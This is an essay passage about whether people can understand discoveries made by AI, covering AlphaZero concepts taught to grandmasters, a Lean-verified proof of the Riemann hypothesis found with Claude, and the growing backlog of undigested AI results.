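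The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that people have limits of a different kind. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of it. A monkey can't understand what an electron is, even with more time and paper. McGinn suspects that people are in the same position in explaining how the brain produces consciousness. We observe consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing of the brain, and our senses present the brain only as an object in space. McGinn argues that neither can give us a concept that links the two, although the link involves nothing supernatural and another kind of mind might understand it.

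But people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, whereas monkeys don't wonder what electrons are. This suggests that people have some of the concepts they would need to understand the answer, though it doesn't guarantee that they could. People have also found ways to reason about things they can't imagine. Nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions, yet students learn to calculate distances in such a space by adding terms to Pythagoras's theorem. And even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument gives little reason to think that a new material or a proof would be beyond our understanding, because it depends on the peculiar way we know our own minds.

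The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that people as they are now would fall behind. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will merge with their technology, with tiny devices connecting brains to computers in the 2030s. Advanced technology would then be incomprehensible only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

No existing implant does this, and AI is already producing results faster than people can absorb them. A faster connection might not help much either, if Zheng and Meister are right that people act on only about ten bits per second. In that case, the added hardware would have to do some of the thinking, and it is unclear whether the person would understand the result or just have a convenient way to ask a machine. One test would be to ask the person to explain the result with the hardware switched off.

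### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach top chess players ideas from AlphaZero. The program hadn't learned from human games, so some of its ideas might be new to people. Nobody had written these ideas down, so the researchers had to extract them from its neural network.

For each position, AlphaZero's network produces long lists of activations, and the program searches many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search, and assumed that some concept explained the choice. They represented the concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. A position's score for the concept is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight. They looked for the simplest weights that, at every step, scored the position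 in the chosen continuation above those in the rejected ones.

Suppose each position had only three activations. The preferred continuation leads to (4, 7, 1) and then (6, 3, 2), while a rejected one leads to (2, 7, 1) and then (1, 3, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) are enough to separate them, because the preferred continuation scores 4 against 2 at the first position and 6 against 1 at the second. In the layer the researchers mainly used, each position actually had 16,384 activations.

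To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts too well for them to count as new, which would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

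Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took three or four concepts each. They first chose moves in four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages imply these numbers of correct answers:

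| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, so in one continuation White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the provocation "clever" and explained what was wrong with the simpler move.

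That comment is better evidence of understanding than the scores are. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player might learn to guess the move without knowing the reasons for it. The scores could also miss some learning, since grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson, but missed it afterwards in a new position that tested the same concept.

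The study shows that people can probably learn some of what a superhuman program knows, which is evidence against the idea that such knowledge is generally beyond them. It can't show how much they could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another program had learned from examples. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the magazine doubts the method would work as well outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists want to be able to explain their methods to one another, while a grandmaster only needs to find the move.

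### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians expect to learn from a proof why something is true. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture, made in 1859, that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

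The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several independent checking programs then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

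None of this required anyone to understand the argument, but somebody did have to understand what it proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that no computer can check whether the roughly twenty lines stating the theorems mean what mathematicians intend. People therefore had to read those lines very carefully to trust the 17 million lines. For example, Alpöge's release also covered a family of related functions, and in two of the statements about them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would let in genuine exceptions and make the statement false.

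Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge bet most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a thing counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight. By their definition, Alpöge had not yet produced one. But the hypothesis is true whichever definition we choose, and people can now safely rely on it. Mathematicians lacked an explanation for it on 21 November.

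### How far the explanation has got

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and proves the same theorems (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone who read 400 lines a day would need 116 years for the original and about six months for the compact edition. Limits on speed and memory can therefore matter less than Deutsch's critics might fear, if somebody finds a shorter proof.

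The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand, though. Sernau's edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. A mostly machine-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had about 13 million lines in August 2026, yet number theorists have understood the human proof of that theorem since the 1990s. A Lean proof must include every detail, including many that a specialist would skip.

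Mathematicians have also shortened proofs without AI. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the proof, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Abel published a proof in six pages.

People already understand the outline of the Riemann proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

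1. Certain sums over prime numbers stay below an upper limit.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums above the limit, so there are none on that side.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the limit holds, which takes long chains of constructions from several advanced parts of number theory.

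The longer guides stop at the same place. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, released 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 pages the day after that, written with three AI systems. He reduces the upper limit to 13 hypotheses in classical terms, none of which he proves outright, and states what he takes from the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) also lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it takes on trust.

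None of this amounts to understanding the whole proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The age of post-comprehensible AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote in early December that nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands how the proof works, and that understanding it could take years. Alpöge had said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Many people want to catch up. Hundreds of mathematicians came to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

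There is no sign yet that the proof contains ideas people can't form. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That is more than most specialists know, but a group of them might cover it between them and so understand the proof collectively, as engineers understand a car.

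Alpöge is more optimistic. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks a difficult argument is a sign that mathematicians are using the wrong concepts. If so, better definitions could eventually make the proof short enough for one person to understand.

Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to a wider class of functions, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Adapting a method is usually good evidence of understanding it. But this extension doesn't show that any person understands the method well enough to adapt it, because AI did much of the work in the projects McBurnett describes.

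### Results that are easier to digest

Some of AI's other results in 2026 were much easier to understand. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July an AI model called Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions, which also settles the question for higher dimensions.

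A mathematician can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different inputs to the same output and therefore has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. So a person can be certain within minutes that the conjecture is false without knowing what makes the example work or where to look for another, which is what digestion has to explain.

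In one computer science result, people understood AI's ideas before publishing them. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect everything in a network, such as 1,000 villages by cable. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades.

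Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) relays researchers' statement that AI had generated all the main ideas behind their result, and that their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify them. At least three people seem to have understood the result by the time anyone else heard of it. To simplify the argument safely, they had to know which parts were unnecessary, although AI may have helped with that too.

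In September, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians had valued solutions as a sign of progress towards their real goal, understanding. Solutions were a reliable sign while people found the proofs, because someone who had spent seven years on a problem usually came to understand it. Now that AI can find them, a company can get a solution without gaining that understanding.

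### Physics without a proof checker

Physicists may have a harder time than mathematicians. Newsroom America reports that Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions fairly soon that physicists can't understand. He considers this unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science". But he doesn't think it is inevitable. Tools, possibly using AI themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

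Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, considers what would happen if physicists had a theory that predicted experiments extremely accurately but that nobody could understand. They could still use it, much as a chess player can copy a computer's move. But scientists also use theories to find errors, suggest new hypotheses by analogy and judge when a theory will stop working, which is hard to do with a theory they don't understand.

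That last loss matters more in physics than in mathematics. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers. A physical theory may pass 10,000 experiments at ordinary temperatures and then fail near absolute zero. Physicists can guess where it might fail if they know its assumptions, but if they have only its predictions, they have to wait for it to fail.

VandeHei reports that Jack Clark has suggested a new field for such cases, "Machine Hermeneutics", which would interpret and explain science done by machines. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, traditionally of texts such as the Bible. The idea has a precedent in a Ted Chiang short story, discussed in 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), in which superintelligent "metahumans" have left ordinary people behind. Human scientists no longer do original research, and instead take apart the metahumans'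 devices and watch their experiments to work out what the metahumans are doing.

Unlike Chiang's scientists, who have to work from the outside, people who study AI's discoveries can usually ask the AI for the steps, a simpler case or another explanation. With AI's help, mathematicians are already doing Clark's proposed job for the Riemann proof, and their first few weeks of work suggest that it is feasible but slow.

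### When results arrive faster than people can digest them

Even if Deutsch is right and people could understand any result, they might still fall further behind each year. Suppose AI produces 100 important results a year and people have time to understand 60. The backlog grows by 40 a year and reaches 200 after five years. People could come to understand any one of those 200 results, but they couldn't keep up with all of them. If AI then stopped producing results, people would need another three years and four months to clear the backlog.

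AI's output would probably grow. If it rose by 20% a year, about 744 results would arrive in the first five years, and people would not yet have understood 444 of them. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt each, according to Torres. At 60 results a year, people would need more than six years to understand that release.

A backlog does little harm if the undigested results are unimportant and people can tell which ones matter. Mathematicians have always ignored most of what other mathematicians publish. A backlog does more harm when new results build on undigested ones. If a result depends on ten others that nobody has digested, people have to digest all 11 to understand it fully. At 60 results a year, that takes more than two months of everybody's time. An AI system that keeps building on its own work could therefore make each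 new result take longer for people to digest, even if no single step gets harder.

People could also spend more of their time digesting results. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should focus less on being first to solve a problem and more on explaining, refereeing and improving proofs. Tao thinks the most valuable part is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT similarly want exposition and teaching to earn recognition, which they have rarely done. If universities hired people for explaining AI's results, the 60 might become 80 without any new technology.

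### AI explainers and who checks them

AI could raise the number much further. It can draft an explanation, adapt it to what the reader already knows and answer questions at any hour. Digesting a result might then take days instead of weeks. Rubinstein's guide reached 265 pages in two days, which no mathematician could have managed alone.

McBurnett reports that Tao considers AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Readers new to the subject may not notice, because they don't yet know about the interesting points.

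An explanation can also be wrong when the result is right. Lean checks the formal proof, but not an English explanation of it. An AI explainer could say that a proof works because of a certain symmetry when the symmetry plays no part in it. Readers who believed this would discover the mistake only when they tried to use the symmetry on another problem. Jeannot's opaque theories raise the same danger, since people who need AI to explain a theory have little else to check the explanation against.

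Checking AI explanations takes time, which reduces their benefit. Suppose specialists need ten days of work to digest a result and have 600 working days a year between them, enough for 60 results. If AI explanations cut the work to four days per result, they can digest 150 a year. With 100 new results arriving each year, they would clear a backlog of 200 in four years. But if they spend another two days checking each explanation, they can digest only 100 a year, and the backlog stays at 200. Specialists who are behind will be tempted to skip the checking, especially if the first 50 explanations they checked were all correct.

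AI can do part of the checking. On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that assumed something equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mathematicians could check AI's explanations in the same way. If an AI attributes a proof's success to a particular assumption, they can delete that assumption, and if Lean still accepts the proof, the explanation is wrong.

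Lean can't check whether an explanation picks out the main idea, or whether a reader has understood it. Schut and colleagues tested what their grandmasters had learned by giving them new puzzles, and mathematicians could do something similar. After studying an explanation of the Riemann proof, a number theorist could try to predict, without AI, which related functions the same method would work for and where it would fail. Lean could then check any proofs the number theorist wrote based on those predictions.
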